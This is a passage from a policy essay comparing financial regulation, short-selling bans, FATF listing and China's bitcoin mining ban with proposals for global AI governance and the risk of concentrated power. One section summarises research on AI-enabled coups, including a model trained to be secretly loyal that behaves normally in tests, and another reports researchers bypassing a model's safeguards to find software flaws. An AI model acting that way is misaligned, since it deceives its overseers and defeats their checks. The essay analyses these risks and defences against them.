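This pressure is much weaker on the countries that control the main markets. The committee grades how well its members follow the standards and publishes the results. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. The committee finished a further package in 2017, and American regulators did not propose rules for it until July 2023. About a year later, after a campaign by large banks, the regulators said they would cut the planned increase in those banks' capital by roughly half.

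An AI safety standard could spread in the same way if the United States and the chip-making countries denied chips or customers to companies that ignored it. But as with banking, nobody could easily use that threat against the United States.

### What the 2008 crisis revealed

The 1988 accord worked best for loans that stayed on a bank's own books. Banks responded by moving loans into separate companies, often called conduits, which borrowed short-term to buy them. The bank promised to lend to the conduit if investors stopped doing so. From 2004, American regulators required only a tenth as much capital against many of these promises as against an ordinary loan. Moving $100 million of company loans into a conduit could cut the capital a bank needed from $8 million to $800,000, even though the bank still bore most of the risk.

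Investors stopped lending to many conduits in August 2007, and banks had to keep their promises. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2011) cites research showing that such vehicles had increased the banks' effective borrowing. The official capital figures had made the banks look safer than they were.

European banks also reduced the capital they had to hold by paying AIG, an American insurer, to protect them against losses. AIG's financial products unit ran much of this business from London. At the end of 2007 AIG reported about $379 billion of such contracts, written mainly for this purpose. This weakness in European capital rules later became a risk to American taxpayers, when their government committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG, although it eventually got its money back.

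Basel III, which the committee agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, requires better-quality capital and limits total borrowing as well as risk-weighted lending. It also limits large banks' use of their own models to calculate some risk weights, which Basel II had allowed in 2004. Under the final rules, a bank's own model can't reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give.

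An AI company could similarly use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. Regulators could then count more kinds of computation, as Basel III covered more kinds of borrowing. But bank regulators have usually closed such gaps only after a crisis.

### Banks lend more where rules are weaker

Rules also affected which countries banks chose. Banks' claims on foreigners grew from $7.8 trillion in 1995 to $32.9 trillion in 2007, according to figures cited in *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* (Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada, 2023). To see where that growth went, Houston and colleagues tracked how banks from 26 mostly rich countries lent and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They measured each country's rules with three surveys of bank regulators, and adjusted for income, population, distance, language and lasting differences between countries.

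The amount that banks had in a foreign country grew by 2.9% in an average year. Compared with that average, the effects of regulation were fairly large:

- It grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country that restricted banks' activities least than in the country that restricted them most.
- If a bank's home country had stricter capital rules by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), its foreign claims grew 1.05 points faster.
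- If the foreign country's capital rules were stricter by the same amount, growth there was 0.77 points slower.

If the countries with the fewest and the most restrictions started with the same amount of foreign bank money, a gap of 2.25 percentage points a year would leave the country with the fewest restrictions with about 25% more after ten years.

But weak rules weren't enough by themselves, because banks also wanted courts that would make borrowers repay. A typical improvement in lenders' legal rights went with about 6% faster growth, a bigger effect than any in the list. Differences in regulation also mattered more when the foreign country was rich and protected property well. An AI company looking for weaker rules would probably be just as selective, since it would need reliable electricity, chips and protection from having its models seized or stolen.

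Houston and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with governments changing their rules in response to flows of money. They tried several methods to deal with this, and the main results held. Another limitation is that the surveys record what the rules are better than how strictly governments enforce them.

Regulatory arbitrage isn't always harmful. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than the banks they bought. Karolyi concluded that some forms of arbitrage may not be a cause for concern. A well-run bank that buys a weak one abroad might make it safer. An AI company that moved abroad to avoid paperwork might also take good safety practices with it, but those practices would be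 little reassurance if the company had moved to escape a ban on building superintelligence.

### Comparing bans on short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. In September 2008, as bank shares collapsed, regulators around the world hurried to ban or restrict the practice. Christopher Cox, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said the American ban on shorting financial shares would "restore equilibrium to markets".

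Countries banned short-selling on different dates and for different shares, and some had no ban. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, used these differences to estimate how the bans affected 16,491 stocks in 30 countries between January 2008 and June 2009. They looked mainly at the spread, which is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. The average spread in their sample was 4.05%, so someone who bought $10,000 of a typical share and immediately sold it would lose about $400.

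The table gives the change in the spread, in percentage points, that went with each rule. A partial ban covered only financial shares.

| Rule | All countries with data on spreads | 12 countries with partial bans, adjusted for each day's market conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on selling without borrowing the shares first** | +1.28 | +0.23 |
| **Ban on all short selling** | +1.98 | +0.46 |
| **Duty to disclose short sales** | −0.65 | −0.50 |

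The estimates in the right-hand column are probably more reliable, because they remove the effect of panic that hit every share on the same day. Beber and Pagano found increases about twice as large as those in that column when they matched banned shares with similar exempt ones over the 50 days before and after a ban. The bans raised trading costs and disclosure lowered them, whichever method is used.

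The bans also failed to support share prices, except possibly in the United States, where the government announced a bank rescue at about the same time. By the end of December, Cox thought the costs of the American ban appeared to "outweigh the benefits".

Investors could partly get around a ban by using options to bet against a company, and bans did less harm to shares that had options. When a company's shares traded in two countries, a ban in its home country widened the spread in both.

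Economists could learn all this only because regulators had disagreed. If every country had banned short selling on the same day, Beber and Pagano would have had no exempt countries for comparison. This supports Brandeis's argument for local experiments, at least when a failed experiment is tolerable. The bans are weaker evidence on whether to forbid superintelligence, since regulators meant them to calm markets for a few months and could lift them once they disappointed.

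### When federal law removed state protections

By 2004 many American states had laws against predatory lending. They restricted loan terms such as prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and can trap them in a bad one. In January of that year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, ruled that these laws didn't apply to the banks it supervised. Other lenders in the same states still had to obey them.

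In *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015) compared the two groups' loans before and after the ruling. They compared loans made in the same county in the same month, so that a local housing boom wouldn't distort the result, and also checked against states without such laws. After the ruling, national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to make loans with prepayment penalties, and their borrowers' credit scores were on average 40 points lower than before.

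The ruling also changed the behaviour of lenders still bound by state law. They couldn't copy every feature of the national banks' loans, but they offered more of the risky loans that state law allowed. They became 7% more likely to make loans with adjustable rates, and 4% to 5% more likely to make loans on which borrowers could put off repaying the principal. This happened where national banks had a large share of the market, but not where their share was small. In the more competitive counties, these lenders' loans were also 3.5% more likely to default.

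These figures come from a draft of *Partial deregulation and competition*. The published version (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) reports the same pattern and adds that the other lenders attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. The ruling was far from the whole cause of the mortgage crisis. The draft estimates that its direct effect explains about a tenth of the growth in predatory loan features.

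Exempting some companies from a rule can weaken it for their competitors too, which is a reason to make any federal AI law a minimum that states can add to.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest any large country has come to banning a kind of private computing. Miners run computers that make trillions of guesses at a number, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The total rate of guessing, known as the hash rate, measures the network's computing power.

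The best-known estimates of where Bitcoin miners work come from a research centre at Cambridge University. The centre receives location data from some mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computers and share rewards (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New interactive Bitcoin mining map launched*, 2020). Pool operators can see roughly where members connect from, unless the members disguise their internet addresses.

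China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021). The government began its crackdown in May 2021, and China's recorded share was zero in July and August. Kazakhstan's share rose from 7.3% in May to 18.1% in August, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022). China's share jumped back to 22.3% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.1%, second to the United States at 37.8%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

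Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers thought many miners had never stopped. These miners had probably hidden behind foreign internet addresses over the summer, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident. Some also split their machines among small sites or used electricity from outside the public grid, which made officials less likely to notice them.

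The drop to zero therefore mostly reflects how miners disguised themselves. Comparing April 2021 with January 2022 is more useful, though miners might have been hiding in January too. If the whole network had about the same computing power in both months, the ban and the earlier decline together removed just over half of China's mining. Halving an industry within a year is a substantial effect, although K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022) describes it as a failure. A different tracker, Hashrate Index, put China's share at 12% in 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). It uses its own method, so comparing its figure with the earlier ones doesn't show whether mining in China has declined since 2022.

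Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than frontier AI training, so secret training may be possible to stop even though a government as powerful as China's can't find all the mines on its territory. Each mining machine works almost independently, so an owner can put ten in a barn and another ten in a factory, whereas frontier training works best with thousands of chips at one site. A ban that relied on finding training runs on a few dozen chips would probably be evaded as widely as China's mining ban.

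Bitcoin also has a public record of its total computing power, and mining pools can see where at least some of it comes from. AI training has no such record, so if a country banned large training runs, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether developers had stopped, moved or continued in secret.

### Pressure by public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. Assessors from other countries examine a government's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF publishes the names of governments with serious gaps, but it isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone.

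The FATF puts a country that agrees to fix its problems on its "grey list", and can put one that doesn't cooperate on its "black list". It asks other countries to take countermeasures against those on the black list. It doesn't restrict transactions with grey-listed countries, but many banks avoid them because each payment requires more checking.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is probably smaller partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what investors had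 already done in anticipation. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF estimate means about $1.9 billion less flowing in each quarter, and the newer estimate means about $325 million to $650 million less.

Leaving the list restored only 40% to 70% of the lost flows, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them. Earlier studies disagreed, and some found no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results don't show that listing reduces money laundering. A government may pass the recommended laws to get off the list and still do little about the crime.

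Most of the countries under pressure had no direct say in the FATF's standards. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 jurisdictions, including Albania, Ghana, Jamaica and Pakistan, and none was a full FATF member. They belonged only to regional bodies that apply its standards. Members can be listed too, as Turkey and South Africa later were. Critics cited by Lagarda and Verastegui argue that listing can trap developing countries in a cycle of superficial compliance that harms their economies.

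A list for AI could name countries that let companies train very large models without inspection. Chip makers and cloud companies might then avoid those countries even without a legal ban. The list could work well against a small country that tried to attract AI companies with weak rules, but it would do little to restrain the United States or China. It would also invite the complaint that rich countries were making the rules for everyone else.

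### What the rules cost

Capital rules make borrowing slightly more expensive. In 2010 economists working with the Basel Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of required capital would raise interest rates on loans by about 0.13 points. They weighed this against banking crises, which had begun in an average country once every 20 to 25 years. The median estimate of what a crisis cost was 63% of one year's output. If L is that cost and a rule reduces the yearly chance of a crisis by d, its expected benefit each year is:

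B = d × L

A rule that cut the chance of a crisis by one percentage point would therefore be worth about 0.63% of output a year. The figure is rough because economists disagree about how long the damage lasts, but they had dozens of past crises to study. AI regulators can do the same calculation, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one or the damage it would do.

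The benefits of the other rules are harder to find. The short-selling bans made trading more expensive without clearly supporting prices. China's mining ban may have worsened bitcoin's effect on the environment, according to Cambridge data reported by TRT World. Some of the miners who left China had used hydroelectric power there, and many moved to Kazakhstan, which relies heavily on coal.

### Who gained power

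Regulators from a few rich countries gained influence over banks everywhere. China, India and Brazil joined the Basel Committee only in 2009, more than 20 years after the accord that their banks had come under pressure to follow. But the committee never gained the power to inspect or close banks. Each government kept that power, which limits how much anyone could abuse the system.

Large banks gained influence too. They had lobbied to use their own risk models under Basel II, and these models often let them hold less capital. AI companies that design the tests for their own systems have a similar conflict of interest. A floor like the one in Basel III needs a standard measure, which AI doesn't yet have.

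American banks could also choose their regulator. The OCC gets nearly all its money from fees on the banks it supervises, so it gains when a bank switches from state to federal supervision. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched their main American banks in 2004, the year of the preemption ruling. They may have had other reasons, but a regulator that competes for the companies it regulates has a motive to be lenient, and so does a country that competes for AI laboratories.

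### How AI research differs from money

A government can lend to a failing bank or replace its depositors' money, but it would have no comparable remedy if a dangerous model escaped. Financial regulators can therefore tolerate some evasion of their rules, whereas supporters of an AI ban fear that one violation would be enough to cause a disaster.

Bank regulation also improved mainly in response to failures. The collapse of Herstatt Bank led to the Basel Committee, the BCCI scandal led to closer supervision of foreign banks, and the 2008 crisis led to Basel III. Regulators could learn the same way from AI accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but not from one that killed everyone.

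Data centres are much harder to move than money, so AI training should escape a national rule more slowly than lending does, at least while developers still need large data centres.

Governments also want different things from the two industries. Nearly all of them lose when a foreign bank collapses, so they share an interest in making every bank safer. In AI, many governments want to be ahead of other countries, and Lancieri expects such conflicting interests to hold back common rules and push countries towards isolationism. Even in banking, where their interests overlapped much more, governments took 14 years after Herstatt's collapse to set a common minimum for capital.

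## Whether a global regime would concentrate power

A global regime able to prevent superintelligence would need far stronger powers than the Basel Committee has, and whoever held those powers might use them for other purposes. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people make the decisions that affect everyone else, and when courts, voters or rivals find it harder to stop them.

### Five routes

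Governments might continue the AI research that they forbid companies to do. A public monopoly is designed to allow this, and a licence regime could allow it by exempting military laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar inequality between governments by letting five states keep nuclear weapons. A ban that applies to governments as well as companies avoids the problem, as long as inspectors can enter military sites.

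Enforcement also requires surveillance. Any worldwide limit on training would require someone to find the chips, and a limit on research would require someone to watch the researchers. A public monopoly would also need to watch its own staff to prevent leaks. Local rules on particular uses need the least surveillance, since a city that regulates hiring software only has to check employers' records.

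Licences can protect the companies that already hold them from competition. This problem is worse under a global licence than a national one, because a start-up that is refused a global licence can't apply in another country, and large companies have only one regulator to lobby. Exempting small developers would help. A ban removes the need for licences, but it lets the owners of today's best models keep selling them while barring newcomers from building better ones.

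Whoever controls the chips can decide who uses AI. MIRI's draft treaty would put every large cluster in a declared facility, and the treaty's technical body could tell a country to move its chips into fewer places. This would simplify inspections, but it would also make it easier for a government to cut off an opposition party or a newspaper from AI. Local rules don't remove this danger, because the United States already controls exports of most advanced chips.

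People also could not escape a worldwide rule by moving. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed gene-cloning research in the 1970s, Walter Gilbert did his experiments in England. Supporters of an AI ban want to stop researchers from avoiding it this way, but that would also leave people unable to get away from the rule if it turned out to be mistaken or abusive.

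| Route | Ban that binds states too | Public monopoly | Global licensing | Local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **States keep what companies lose** | Only if inspectors can't enter military sites | Certain | Likely if governments exempt themselves | Up to each government |
| **Surveillance** | Chip owners and AI researchers | The same people, plus the project's staff | Licence holders, and anyone who might train without a licence | Companies in one place |
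| **Protection for existing companies** | Some, since today's models stay in use | None, since one project replaces them | High | Low if small companies are exempt |
| **Control through chips** | High | High | High | High for the United States, low for most others |
| **Nowhere to go** | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone refused a licence | No |

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for accepting such powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance.

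According to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it governs itself very differently. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no global authority can reliably stop states from harming each other. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon they could get.

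Some arithmetic shows why ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. If N people have access to a destructive technology, a fraction q of them want to use it, and the police stop a share d of those, the number who succeed is:

A = N × q × (1 − d)

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99% of 8,000 attackers would miss 80, and police who stopped 99.9% would miss eight. The world might survive the loss of eight cities, but if each attacker could destroy the world, the police would have to stop all of them.

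Bostrom describes a possible form of such policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues for strong global governance, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the person who killed everyone else.

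He presents the hypothesis as one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't propose building this system now and leaves the overall judgement to others. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards a world where bombs are easy to make, and thinks relying too much on governance is also dangerous.

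Bostrom's case for watching everyone doesn't yet fit frontier AI. He accepts that when a weapon needs rare materials, restricting them works well, and frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips. The people building frontier AI are trying to make useful products, not to kill anybody, so the danger is closer to an accident than to an attack. Bostrom's argument for global governance applies to that danger better than his argument for policing individuals does. This could change if training became cheap. Miotti warns in Persuasion that terrorists might eventually be able to build superintelligence themselves.

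### Caplan on permanent totalitarianism

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about a worse one. In his chapter on totalitarianism, quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

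His argument starts from how such governments have ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. A totalitarian government that wanted to last would therefore have to choose successors who shared its beliefs. But according to a post on Econlib (2005), it can't shut out foreign influence without falling behind its free rivals, and that influence may weaken the next generation's loyalty. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals that could defeat it in a war and no free countries for its officials to envy.

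Caplan's estimate depends heavily on the number of countries. He lowers it to 0.1% if there are at least as many independent countries as now, and raises it to 25% if there is only one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of world government. These numbers are guesses, but they show that he mainly fears a single government rather than treaties in general.

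An AI treaty would leave each country its own army, police and taxes, so it would be a long way from world government. MIRI's draft would still be a step towards one, since members could attack a country that had never joined. The UN Security Council can already authorise force against countries that object, and the rivalry between its permanent members has usually restrained it. The United States and China would probably restrain each other too, unless both benefited from using the regime against everyone else.

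Caplan also considers any technology that solves the problem of succession a great danger. Advanced AI might do that by letting a dictator test the loyalty of every possible successor, or leave behind a system that keeps enforcing the dictator's orders. Caplan's argument is therefore a reason both to restrict some kinds of AI and to fear whoever enforces the restrictions.

### Does one more ban add much to state power?

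Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even without a world government, limiting who may have powerful AI leaves everyone dependent on a few developers, so a flaw in one model can affect everything built on it. Fewer outsiders can study the models or use them to build defences. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, governments will have concentrated power to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

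Concentration of power is a strong objection to global licensing and to a public monopoly, because both give a few organisations access to models that others can't have. It is a weaker objection to a ban that covers everyone, since nobody would get the more powerful models.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the broader worry about state power in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and call one more restricted research programme "a drop in the bucket". They argue that nuclear arms treaties didn't produce totalitarianism, and that their proposed ban would stop governments from building superintelligence too. They also argue that enforcement needn't intrude on ordinary life, because frontier AI still requires huge numbers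 of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

But they concede that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, if chips and algorithms keep improving. The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft shows how quickly the position could change. To keep the same abilities out of unmonitored hands while algorithms become g times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the limit after t years to:

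n = 16 ÷ gᵗ

The middle column below shows when that limit would reach a single H100. The last column shows when one H100, running for a year at half its peak speed, could train a model that matches a 2026 frontier model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the limit falls to one chip | Years until one chip can match a 2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **1.8 times** | 4.7 | 18 |
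| **3 times** | 2.5 | 9 |
| **6 times** | 1.5 | 6 |

MIRI set its limit cautiously, so the middle column shows when monitoring would become more intrusive, not when a single chip would become dangerous. The last column may also be too pessimistic, because superintelligence could take much more computation than today's models. On the other hand, the figures don't account for improvements in chips.

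The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares therefore holds for at least the first few years of a ban. After that, it depends on whether the ban also stops progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on better algorithms partly because they doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say such monitoring would be morally undesirable anyway.

That approach spares the owners of ordinary computers but puts AI researchers under surveillance. The researchers are far fewer than Bostrom's 8 billion people, but monitoring what they study, write and teach is more intrusive than counting machines. If some research got past the ban, governments would have to choose between monitoring homes and giving up the limit. A treaty could forbid monitoring home computers from the start, but its supporters would then have to accept that the ban might one day stop working.

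### What could happen without a regime

Leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues think this is the greater danger, because the first controllable superintelligence would probably belong to a private company, with "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in charge of it. They don't explain how they reached that number. This danger arises only if someone can control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts is possible.

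Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a danger that could arise with less advanced AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from others, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their consent.

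Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen in several ways. A head of state might order military robots that obey him rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests but helps them once the army or the civil service has adopted it. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion.

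A public monopoly would increase the danger of exclusive access, since a government would control the one project with the best model. But exclusive access could also arise in a free market if one company got far ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly suggest targeted rules. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors would look for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems. A country could adopt all of these rules on its own. Foreign inspectors would still be useful, because a president planning a coup would be unlikely to enforce rules against it.

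People Matters reports that OpenAI argues competition gives users more choice and helps stop power from concentrating in one organisation. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed. As a leading competitor it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable as long as several companies remain close in capability. If one company's model refuses a customer or favours a political party, people can use another.

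Competition may not stay that close. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Rivals might catch up by copying the leader, or the leader might keep its best model for internal use and pull further ahead. Even with five equally strong companies, a handful of executives could control a large part of the economy. OpenAI's proposal for common limits would require those executives to agree on how capable their products may become, and without outside supervision, that agreement could turn into a cartel.

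Competition between American companies also does little to limit the American government, which has authority over all of them.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used that authority to restrict access to a frontier model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was limited to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

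Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

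The government's legal authority for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that letting someone use a model is an export, since the user receives only answers, not the model. Commerce could reply that people can train a rival model on enough of those answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

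The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, describing the government's position, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got working attack code for only one flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same thing, a result in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time.

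Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned to the public on 1 July. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for research, earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about misuse. These may be sensible safety measures, but the government obtained them in private from a company that couldn't sell its best product until the talks succeeded.

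Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter and didn't need to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary process for testing new models. A voluntary process backed by that threat is close to a licence regime, but it has no published standards or right of appeal. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to thorough testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

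Export controls could also lead to more surveillance. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a foreign user can easily hide behind an American internet address, and that an American can pass a model's answers to anyone. To enforce an export-control order without shutting down the whole service, companies would need to verify who their users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised AI developers to consider controls based on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

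People who fear that a treaty would give governments too much power over AI need to compare it with the power the United States already has. In *Has AI Governance Reached a Turning Point?*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, likens that power to China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. He thinks other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese.

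Those alternatives limited the damage. A business in Brazil that lost access to Fable could switch to a Chinese model, or to an older one from Anthropic. If the United States and China ran a global regime together and agreed to withdraw a model, the business might have nothing comparable to switch to. A treaty that only limited training also wouldn't stop the US government from sending another letter. To reduce the power that one government already has, the treaty would also have to limit when members could cut off each other's access to models.

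### Checks on a global regime

If a power has an expiry date, officials must justify it again to keep it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters or research in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, whose suspension ended after 18 days. The article that creates this power also has no rule against reissuing the same order on day 31.

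Governments often renew powers that are due to expire. In 2001 Congress set a 2005 deadline for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made most of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed another, which officials secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. But after Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, the next deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The deadline led to reform once the public knew how the power was being used, so a regime with expiry dates would also need to publish what its inspectors do.

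Putting an expiry date on the ban would be dangerous if superintelligence were still unsafe by then. Members could instead let the ban continue and put expiry dates on the powers most open to abuse, such as the power to interview researchers or add topics to the list of prohibited research.

Courts can help people whom a regime treats unfairly, although international bodies are usually immune from lawsuits. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected financier of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled the freeze unlawful because he couldn't see the evidence against him. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear complaints like his, and in 2012 it removed him from the list. An AI treaty could give researchers and companies a similar right to see the evidence and appeal, but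 with a much shorter deadline, since a company could fail long before an 11-year dispute ended.

Keeping inspection separate from enforcement makes it harder to invent a violation as an excuse for punishing someone. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, but the separation had given other governments an independent account of the facts, which turned out to be right. An earlier UN mission in Iraq had lost much of its credibility after newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

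MIRI's draft provides little of this separation. Its Executive Council would fund the technical body and could appoint and dismiss its head. For any run in the monitored range, the technical body could demand a copy of the finished model. Over time it would collect models from the whole world, and a spy or a dishonest official could do a lot of harm with them. Letting inspectors test each model where it was trained, without taking a copy, would be safer.

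The 16-chip limit on monitoring is probably the draft's best protection for ordinary people, because few of them own that many. But the emergency power covers this limit too, and the Executive Council could make a reduction permanent. A treaty's main text could set a minimum for the limit, perhaps one or two chips, that only a vote of all members could change.

Voting rules determine whether countries outside the leading powers can block a decision. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea exploration, has a 36-member council that includes separate groups for large investors, mineral exporters and developing countries. When the council can't reach consensus, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any one group opposes it. A similar AI council could require consent from both the countries that own most of the chips and those that own few.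 Countries with few chips could then refuse to renew a power that the United States and China both wanted to keep, though those two might not sign a treaty that allowed this.
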